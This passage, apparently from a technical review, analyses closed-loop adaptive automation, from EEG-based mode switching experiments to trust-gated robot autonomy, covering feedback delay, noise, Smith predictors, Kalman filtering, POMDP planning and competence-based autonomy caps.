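Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested this by replaying recorded mode switches to different people. In the adaptive group, 12 people did the tracking task while their own EEG controlled the mode. The program used the baseline rule and a 20-second window, updated every two seconds. Each of 12 other people was "yoked" to one member of this group and got the same switches at the same times. A third group of 12 got similar numbers of switches at random times. The EEG of the second and third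 groups had no effect on the task.

| Group | Average tracking error | Average workload rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

These averages cover a 16-minute trial with negative feedback and another with positive feedback. The adaptive group had its lowest tracking error in the trial with negative feedback. The groups had similar numbers of switches, so the number alone can't explain the adaptive group's advantage. The timing of the switches apparently had to suit the person doing the task.

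This result is some of the best evidence that automation can usefully respond to a noisy physiological estimate, though the groups were small and the overall difference in tracking error was barely statistically significant. It is also evidence that the index contained real information about the participants, because the adaptive group should have done no better than the others if its switches had come only from random errors.

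The number of switches is much weaker evidence. The adaptive group averaged 68.9 switches in 16 minutes under negative feedback and 50.8 under positive feedback. The program made 480 updates in each trial, so the noise formula predicts 69 switches with no feedback. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because successive EEG readings are not really independent and people's average engagement can drift from the baseline. But noise alone could still cause a switch every 14 seconds. The lower number under positive feedback is a better sign that the feedback had an effect.

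Prinzel and colleagues also compared the index in the two modes:

| Feedback | Average index, manual | Average index, automatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 8.12 | 11.83 |
| Positive | 11.98 | 8.05 |

The program would produce this pattern even from random numbers, though they treat it as confirmation that the system worked as they predicted. Under negative feedback, the program selects automatic mode when the index is high, so the average index in that mode has to be high. The same selection may explain a result that Freeman called an anomaly in 1995: under negative feedback, beta activity was higher in automatic mode, when participants were only watching.

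A better test would use the yoked participants' EEG. Someone else's index selected their mode, so a difference in their EEG between the two modes would show that the task had changed their engagement. Prinzel and colleagues give the averages for each mode only for the adaptive group.

### A task where the yoked group did as well

Freeman (2000), in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, got a different result with a task that required watching instead of steering. Seventy people watched pairs of lines on a screen for 40 minutes and pressed a key when the lines were slightly taller than usual. Under negative feedback, the lines appeared 60 times a minute when the person's engagement was well below baseline, 6 times a minute when it was well above, and 20 times a minute in between.

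People in the negative-feedback group detected the taller lines about as well at the end as at the beginning, and so did their yoked partners, after an early dip. Detection got worse in the positive-feedback group, its yoked partners and a group with randomly ordered rates. Freeman suggests that the pattern of changes may have helped people stay attentive, whether or not it matched their own EEG.

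A simpler explanation is that negative feedback made the task easier. In a similar experiment with 40 people that Prinzel describes, the lines appeared more slowly under negative feedback than under positive feedback for most of the session. Again, the yoked participants did as well as their partners. In Freeman's experiment, a group that saw the lines at a constant 6 per minute detected more of the taller ones than a group that saw them at a constant 60 per minute. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the lower rate.

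Freeman's yoked and random groups provide evidence that the task affected engagement. Across all the groups with changing rates, the index was highest when the lines came fastest, even though the EEG of most people in those groups did not influence the rate.

Frequent changes may also raise the index. It averaged between 5.7 and 5.9 in the group with a constant 60 lines per minute, but between 7 and 9 in the groups with changing rates during their periods at 60. Freeman concludes that switching back and forth increased arousal, though individual differences may explain some of the gap because the groups contained different people. If switching had the same effect on an EEG-based trust estimate, each change of autonomy would disturb the next measurement.

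### Costs that tracking error can miss

Frequent switching can raise workload even when people track well. Prinzel and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Hadley and colleagues had nine people track on schedules with switches every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Like Scallen's pilots, they tracked best on the 15-second schedule, but they rated their workload significantly higher on it.

These participants also had to count occasional high tones. Hadley and colleagues measured the P300, a brain response that usually peaks about 300 milliseconds or more after an unusual event and tends to be smaller when people have less attention to spare. The response was later and smaller with the 15-second timetable than with the slower ones in the EEG recorded five seconds after a change of mode. With the faster timetable, participants probably had less attention for the tones just after a handover,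 although their average tracking was better.

A search robot's operator who needs a few seconds to adjust to each handover might miss a survivor on the video feed, which could matter more than a small improvement in steering. An experiment on trust-gated autonomy would therefore have to measure what operators miss around handovers, as well as their average performance.

People can also learn to make the loop steadier. *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, by Stephens, Dehais and colleagues, describes a 2002 experiment in which participants practised estimating their own engagement, with feedback on their accuracy. When they later worked with an adaptive system, they kept their engagement within a narrower range and needed fewer mode changes. They also performed better and reported a lower workload. The same automation rule can therefore switch less often after its user has had some training,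 even if the sensor is no faster.

Practice complicates any test in which the same people try several delays. If they all start with the shortest delay, they may learn to steady the loop before they reach the longest one, which would then seem less harmful than it is. Experimenters would need to vary the order between participants.

### Loops closed on trust

Li and Zhang's rescue game is closer to the problem, because the robots set their autonomy from estimated trust while students were playing. But trust repair may explain much of the adaptive robots' advantage over the fixed robots, and the two may also have differed in their average level of autonomy.

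Li and Zhang did not include a yoked group, which could have separated some of these effects. Each student in that group would play with robots that repeated the autonomy levels from another student's game, while trust repair worked as before. If these students did as well as the original ones, the benefit would not depend on matching autonomy to the player's current trust.

It is also unclear whether their loop had negative feedback. A robot with more autonomy refuses more orders that conflict with its own reasoning. If a refusal annoys the player, trust falls and then autonomy does too, which is negative feedback, but if the refusal prevents an explosion, trust may rise and give the robot still more autonomy, which is positive feedback. Both could happen in one game. Delay could make the loop oscillate only while the feedback was negative, so a steady autonomy level in this game would not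 prove that the estimator was fast enough.

A record over time of the trust estimate, the autonomy level and the player's orders would show whether autonomy overshot its final level before settling. The outcomes that Li and Zhang report don't show this. Even with such a record, experimenters would have to vary the delay to find out whether it caused any overshoot.

None of these experiments deliberately varied the delay of a trust estimate. The window experiment that Prinzel describes comes closest among those with real people in the loop, but it measured engagement rather than trust. Williams and colleagues' 2024 simulation varied the minimum time between updates in a loop that included trust, but the commander was simulated.

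An experiment on delay could work even if trust changed very slowly. In the earlier example of a threshold robot whose operator's trust has a time constant of 300 seconds, trust swings too little for most rating scales to detect. But another 20 seconds of delay would lengthen the time between mode changes from 39 to about 75 seconds, a difference experimenters could see in the autonomy log.

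## Reducing the effect of delay and noise

The simplest remedy for delay is to make autonomy change less steeply with estimated trust, which requires no new sensor or model of the operator. In the running example, reducing the slope from 10 to 3 lowers the loop gain from 3 to 0.9, and the loop then settles regardless of the delay. The lower slope also reduces the effect of noise, because a measurement error of 0.1 changes autonomy by 0.3 instead of by its full range.

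But the gentler rule also makes the robot adapt less. In the earlier example of a difficult area, trust would fall by 0.04 with fixed autonomy. The steeper rule limits the fall to 0.01, the gentler one only to 0.021.

A low gain is safe at every delay only if trust settles instead of accumulating. The gain also depends on the operator. If an operator's trust reacts twice as strongly to autonomy as the designer assumed, the gentler rule has a gain of 1.8 and a delay margin of 87 seconds. A designer who doesn't know who will use the robot has to choose the slope for the most sensitive likely operator.

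A robot with only two modes can't adjust its autonomy gradually as the trust estimate changes. Designers can make it switch less often by setting separate thresholds for raising and lowering autonomy, or a minimum time in each mode, but it will then respond more slowly to changes in trust.

### Predicting present trust from an old measurement

If the rule has to stay steep, the robot can try to estimate current trust from the delayed measurement. The standard method is the Smith predictor, which dates from 1957. Suppose the trust estimate in the running example is 60 seconds late. This exceeds the delay margin of 40.5 seconds, so without a predictor the swings grow.

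The robot runs a small model of the operator's trust, using the same equation as the running example. The model's only input is the level of autonomy, which the robot knows without delay. The robot also stores what the model's output was 60 seconds ago. It then calculates

predicted trust now = late measurement + (model now − model 60 seconds ago)

and applies the autonomy rule to the result.

For example, suppose a measurement shows that trust was 0.02 below equilibrium a minute ago, and the robot has kept its autonomy 0.1 below equilibrium since then. In the model, trust rises by 0.032 over that minute, partly because it moves back towards equilibrium by itself and partly because the robot makes fewer mistakes, so the predicted trust is now 0.012 above equilibrium. Without the prediction, the robot would keep its autonomy low to correct a shortfall that no longer exists.

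If the model is exactly right and nothing else disturbs trust, the late measurement and the model's old output cancel, leaving only present trust in the feedback. The delay then causes no swings. For example, if the designer shifts the autonomy rule slightly, trust moves to its new equilibrium with a time constant of 15 seconds, as it would with no delay.

The predictor can't show a loss of trust that its model doesn't predict. According to *Predictive Control*, a textbook chapter, the response to an outside disturbance is the same as with no feedback until the delay has passed. In the difficult area, trust falls by about 0.026 before it begins to recover slowly towards 0.01 below equilibrium, with a time constant of about 60 seconds. If the robot can detect its own failures, the designer can add them to the model, which helps with those failures but not with anything the robot doesn't detect.

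The predictor doesn't reduce noise either. Measurement errors reach the autonomy rule just as they would in a loop with no delay.

### When the model of the operator is wrong

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives the exact equation for a loop in which the predictor's model differs from the real process. Putting the running example into it shows how wrong each assumption can be, if the other two are right, before the swings stop dying away:

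| Assumption | Value in the model | Safe true values, slope 10 | Safe true values, slope 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in trust caused by full autonomy | 0.3 | 0 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.63 |
| Trust time constant | 60 s | 17 s or more | 26 s or more |
| Delay | 60 s | 0 to 194 s | 52 to 68 s |

With a slope of 10, the loop still settles if the predictor's value for any one of these is off by a factor of two, though not always smoothly. For example, if the true effect of autonomy is 0.6, trust swings with a period of about 150 seconds, and each swing is 38% as large as the last.

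However, the swings grow if this operator's trust both reacts twice as strongly and moves twice as fast as the model assumes, although neither error would cause this alone. The two errors could easily occur together in an operator who reacts sharply to mistakes.

Trust that changes more slowly than the model assumes never destabilises this loop if the other two values are right. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume that trust changes at the fastest plausible rate. For new operators, Williams and colleagues propose starting from their fitted model of the whole population or of one cluster of operators. But the time constants of their clusters differ more than tenfold, so a predictor based on an average operator could be badly wrong for some people.

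With a slope of 40, the delay has to be right to within about 8 seconds. Wafi also gives a simple limit below which a delay error is always safe. In the running example, this limit is the trust time constant divided by the loop gain, which is 20 seconds at a slope of 10 and 5 seconds at a slope of 40. *Predictive Control* gives a more extreme case, with a fast controller and a delay eight times the process time constant, where a 7% error in the delay is enough to make the loop unstable.

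Such accuracy is unrealistic when the delay comes from a person, who may answer a question after 5 seconds or after 40. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* says that the Smith predictor may perform worse when the delay varies a lot, and bases its own correction on the longest expected delay. In the running example, this should work with a slope of 10, because a constant delay shorter than the model assumes is harmless at that slope, but it is harmful with a slope of 40.

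A predictor can help even when its model is imperfect. *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020) reports simulations of a process with a long delay, in which a Smith predictor with a somewhat inaccurate model performed slightly worse than one with the right model but better than an ordinary controller.

The method works less well if trust accumulates. Suppose something steadily pushes trust down, such as a badly lit building. With no delay, the loop would hold trust a little below equilibrium, but with the predictor and a 60-second delay, trust settles four times as far below, even if the model is exactly right. This happens because the robot lowers its autonomy, the model predicts that trust is rising as a result, and the prediction hides part of the real shortfall.

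### Correcting a fast signal with occasional reports

A fast signal such as gaze or skin conductance can reveal a sudden change in trust, but it drifts for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot. Self-reports drift less, but they are too slow and too few. An estimator can combine them by treating the drift as something else to estimate:

fast signal = trust + bias + noise

self-report = trust + noise

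*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes this trick for the Kalman filter, which then estimates the sensor's bias along with the quantity of interest. Suppose the fast signal indicates a trust of 0.75 and the operator then reports 0.60. If reports are usually accurate, the filter attributes most of the difference to bias and subtracts that bias from later readings.

Robots already use this method for navigation. A gyroscope measures turning quickly, but a small constant error, or bias, accumulates. In *FusionCore* (2026), a navigation filter for mobile robots, a bias of about half a degree per second would put the robot's heading off by 55 degrees after two minutes. The filter estimates the bias within 40 seconds, and the heading error then stays bounded.

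A trust estimator gets corrections much less often. Suppose the fast signal's bias drifts randomly by about 0.05 in a minute, and the operator gives a report every five minutes with a typical error of 0.05. Even if the fast signal has no other noise, the typical error of the combined estimate grows from about 0.05 just after a report to 0.12 just before the next. An error of 0.12 is larger than the span of the example autonomy rule. With a report every minute, the error would stay between 0.04 and 0.06.

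Without reports, the filter can't separate drift from a real change in trust. *Invariant Stochastic Filtering on SE(3) for Inertial-Encoder State Estimation* (2026) addresses the same problem in a robot arm. Its filter stops updating its estimate of the gyroscope's bias when the joint-angle sensor that reveals the bias is unavailable. A trust estimator could also stop updating its drift estimate when reports are missing, but its errors would keep growing until the operator reported again.

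Some errors don't fit the equation. If each handover startles the operator, the bias jumps when the robot has changed its autonomy, and a filter tuned for slow drift will treat the jump as a change in trust. If skin conductance rises with trust in one person and falls with it in another, subtracting a constant won't correct the difference. And if people's answers overstate their trust, the combined estimate will also be too high.

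The estimator also has to compare measurements that describe the same moment. Suppose trust has just fallen from 0.75 to 0.60, and the fast signal shows this correctly. A report then arrives that gives the operator's trust as it was a minute ago, 0.75. If the estimator compares this report with the newest reading, it calculates a bias that doesn't exist and raises the estimate back towards 0.75.

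Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a timing problem of this kind in *CRiDiT*. Fifteen people did hiring, financial or legal tasks with a chatbot. A program estimated each person's trust from whether they accepted an answer and how they rated it, and compared this with a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness. In one session, an observer planted a flaw in an answer, and the chatbot's score dropped at once to 0.49. The participant hadn't seen the answer yet, so their trust estimate was still 0.88, and the program recorded serious over-trust. At the next step, after the participant had rated the answer, the estimate was 0.65. Ding and colleagues attribute the over-trust reading to the order of the updates.

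A late measurement is usually handled by going back to the estimate for the time it describes, correcting that estimate, and then reapplying every measurement that has arrived since. *MINS* (2023), a navigation paper, warns that this can take too much computing for a system with cameras and laser scanners. A trust estimator tracks only a few numbers, so it would need very little computing to do the same.

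It would also be a mistake to hold the last report and feed it to the filter every second. The filter would count one answer as 60 separate answers per minute and greatly understate the uncertainty of its estimate. *LMI Optimization Based Multirate Steady-State Kalman Filter Design* (2026) likewise warns that holding old values between measurements can misrepresent their uncertainty.

### Asking when the answer could change something

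A robot could track the uncertainty in its trust estimate, as a Kalman filter does, and ask the person about their trust when that uncertainty exceeds a limit, rather than at fixed intervals. Williams and colleagues' event-triggered framework applies a similar idea to status updates and commands.

But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to interrupt someone. If the threshold for high autonomy is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.9, even a large error probably makes no difference. A better rule is to ask when

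chance of being in the wrong mode × cost of staying in it > cost of asking

Suppose that staying in the wrong mode does the team about as much harm as losing a minute of work, and that asking a question takes 5 seconds. If the answer would settle whether the mode is wrong, the robot should ask once the chance of being in the wrong mode exceeds 1 in 12.

Suppose also that the estimate's typical error is 0.045 after an answer and that trust drifts randomly by about 0.022 in 10 seconds. The robot should then ask again after about 65 seconds if the estimate stays at 0.7, but it can wait 15 minutes if the estimate stays at 0.9.

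The saving is smallest when negative feedback and a threshold rule keep trust near the threshold, which is also when the problem is worst. The robot would then have to ask about once a minute or more often. The rule for when to ask also relies on the calculated uncertainty, which can be low just when trust has collapsed for a reason the model doesn't include. A designer would probably want the robot to ask after any failure it detects, however certain the estimate appears to be.

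How disruptive a question is also depends on its timing. Dekarske and colleagues' participants mostly rated the robot just after it had placed a block, when a question would probably interrupt them less than in the middle of a task. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, rule out pop-up questions in real high-risk missions. They would survey people before a mission and rely on less obtrusive signs of trust during it. In a burning building, a question may be so disruptive that the rule never allows one.

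### Acting on a range

Most autonomy rules use a single number, however uncertain it is. In a study by Ding and colleagues, a chatbot's trustworthiness started at 0.925, the midpoint of a range from 0.85 to 1. The program recorded too much or too little trust whenever a person's trust estimate differed from the chatbot's score by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task. The single number therefore hid a range about twice as wide as the threshold. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a decision should use the evidence itself instead of two numbers derived from it.

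The robot can instead change autonomy only when the whole range of plausible trust values is on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the range is 0.55 to 0.72, the robot stays in its current mode. Jeevanandam and Jain's set-based estimator produces such ranges directly, and a Kalman filter's variance can also be used to calculate one.

Suppose trust stays at 0.62 and the robot gets a new estimate every 10 seconds, with independent errors whose standard deviation is 0.05. If the robot changes mode whenever the estimate crosses the threshold, it does so about 163 times an hour. If it changes mode only when the estimate is more than 0.1 past the threshold, it does so about five times an hour.

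This rule works like separate thresholds for switching up and down, except that the gap between them grows with the uncertainty. It has the same drawback of responding more slowly to real changes in trust. If trust dropped to 0.55, the single-number rule would lower autonomy after 12 seconds on average, and the range rule after about a minute. With a very wide range, the robot might never change mode. The designer also has to decide what the robot should do while the range includes the threshold. Keeping the current mode avoids a handover, but if a failure could hurt someone, dropping to low autonomy or asking the operator may be wiser.

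### Planning with a probability of trust

A robot can also weigh the outcomes of each action by the probability of each level of trust. The usual framework is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes how actions change a hidden state, in this case trust, and what evidence that state produces. A program can use this model to compute which action has the best expected long-run result, given the probabilities of the different trust levels.

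*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* reports a large test of this approach from 2020, although the program varied the robot's transparency rather than its autonomy. In each mission, people searched 15 buildings, some of which had gunmen inside. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and its advice was right 70% of the time. Heavy armour made the search slower but safe. Light armour made it faster, but the person lost 20 seconds if there were gunmen inside. At low transparency, the robot gave only its finding and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger, and high transparency also added seven thermal images.

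The researchers fitted a model to data from 196 people, using agreement with the robot as evidence of trust and response time as evidence of workload. They computed three policies that gave different weights to correct and quick decisions, and tested them on two more groups of 100 and 97 people.

The adaptive policies gave intermediate results compared with fixed transparency. People made the best decisions when transparency was always high, but they also took the longest. One adaptive policy led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. Adaptation therefore gave designers more trade-offs between decision quality and speed to choose from, but it didn't beat the fixed settings on both.

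The model allowed for little noise in the trust estimate. In it, people with high trust agreed with the robot 98% of the time, and people with low trust disagreed more than 99% of the time. Starting from even odds, one agreement raises the probability of high trust to 99.7%, and one disagreement lowers it to 2%. "Trust" in this model is therefore almost the same as the person's latest choice. The planning method also assumed that the person's trust and workload would be fully known after the next action, so it could never choose an action to learn about them.

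The adaptive policies sometimes changed transparency rapidly from one building to the next. The researchers had fitted their model to missions with fixed transparency, and they note that the changes themselves might affect trust and workload. The same concern would apply, probably more seriously, to a robot that changed its autonomy this often.

### Robots that decide when to ask for help

Mangalindan and colleagues used a POMDP to decide whether a robot arm should attempt a hard task alone or ask its supervisor to take over. The arm attempted the task alone only if the probability of high trust was above about 0.73.

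Immediate points alone are enough to explain this threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard task was worth 1.25 points on average, and asking for help was worth 1. Allowing for takeovers, an attempt was worth 1.175 points when trust was high and 0.5375 when it was low. If p is the probability of high trust, the two actions are equally good when

1.175p + 0.5375(1 − p) = 1

which gives p = 0.73. Looking further ahead apparently added very little in this task.

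In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the one that didn't, and people reported more trust in the robot that asked. But if the robot's success rates were the same as before, the fitted model can't explain such a large difference. Under the model's probabilities, even a robot that always had its supervisor's high trust would average only about 79 points, and Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates for the robot that never asked add up to about 76. Chance may explain some of the difference, or people may have interrupted the robot that never asked more than the model predicts.

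In the first experiment's data, working alone in hard tasks was worth 1.02 points on average, almost the same as asking for help every time. A robot that always asked for help in hard tasks would therefore have been an equally strong baseline, and a comparison with it would have shown whether the trust estimate was needed.

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, supervisors had to track a moving ball while overseeing the robot. The robot used model predictive control, planning five collections ahead, carrying out only the first step and then planning again. It always worked alone on easy tasks. On hard tasks, it asked for help if the supervisor was paying little attention to the ball, because this suggested that they were watching the robot closely and might step in. Otherwise, it asked only if trust was low.

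Five people worked with this robot and with one that always worked alone. The median score was 65.75 with this robot and 57 with the other, and total interruptions by the supervisors were 16 and 23 respectively. Some of the drop in interruptions is automatic, since nobody can interrupt a robot that has already asked for help. With only five people, the difference in scores could be due to chance.

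This robot's particle filter tracked many possible values of trust, but the robot planned as if a single value were correct. When trust is near the level at which the best action changes, a small error in that value can change what the robot does, just as it can when the robot applies a threshold to a single trust estimate.

In all three systems, the program observed the person's response (agreeing, taking over or leaving the robot alone) before making its next decision, so no observation was late. If a sensor reported a minute late, the planner would also have to track everything the robot had done in that minute. Wafi notes that controllers can learn from such a history, but that this may make the learning problem larger.

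### Setting autonomy by competence and risk

A designer could also stop using trust to set autonomy. The robot's autonomy level would depend on how likely it was to succeed and how much harm a failure would do, and the trust estimate would only affect what the robot told its operator. An error in the estimate would then cause a needless explanation instead of a needless handover. Delay in the estimate could still make explanations start and stop at the wrong times, but it would not affect the autonomy level.

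Basing autonomy on the robot's competence instead of the operator's trust would also address a problem that better sensors cannot fix. If an operator trusts a poor robot too much, even a perfect estimate of that trust will be high, and the usual rule will give the robot more autonomy. A rule based on competence would restrict the robot, which could then warn the operator about its limits.

Webb and Hunt take a position in between: they would decide before a mission when the level of autonomy should change, based on both trust and moral stakes. An unreliable drone near civilians would get less autonomy, while a slow rover mapping an empty building might get full autonomy if people trusted it. In their view, the trust a task requires also changes with the situation, so a robot may have to hand over a decision even though its operator trusts it as much as before. They also want robots to repair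 trust that is too low and dampen trust that is too high, for instance with a timely warning.

It isn't clear how well communication can do this. When Ding and colleagues' program showed only a fixed warning to people it recorded as over-trusting, the estimate of their trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. Explanations and corrections from the chatbot had more effect, but not always in the same direction. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, high transparency was usually the setting most likely to turn high trust into low trust. That may be desirable when the robot is wrong 30% of the time, but it also means that giving people more information may not restore their trust.

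The system also has to estimate the robot's competence. Ding and colleagues took their chatbot's initial score from a general test of language models, which measured little of its ability at the hiring, financial and legal tasks. As a result, the program began every session by recording that the person trusted the chatbot too little. A robot whose competence was overestimated in this way would get too much autonomy, whatever its operator thought.

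The main argument against ignoring operators' trust is that those who distrust a robot will override it anyway, so its effort is wasted. Mangalindan and colleagues' results support this for hard tasks. A rule based on competence alone would have the robot attempt every hard task, since an uninterrupted attempt is worth more than asking for help. But supervisors with low trust took over so often that an attempt was worth only about half as much as asking. In easy tasks they rarely took over, so their distrust hardly mattered.

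Overrides protect only against too little trust, because an operator who trusts the robot too much doesn't intervene. One compromise is to cap the robot's autonomy based on its competence and the risk, and use the trust estimate only to reduce autonomy below that cap. Too much trust then can't give the robot more autonomy than it can handle. Below the cap, a late estimate can still make autonomy oscillate.
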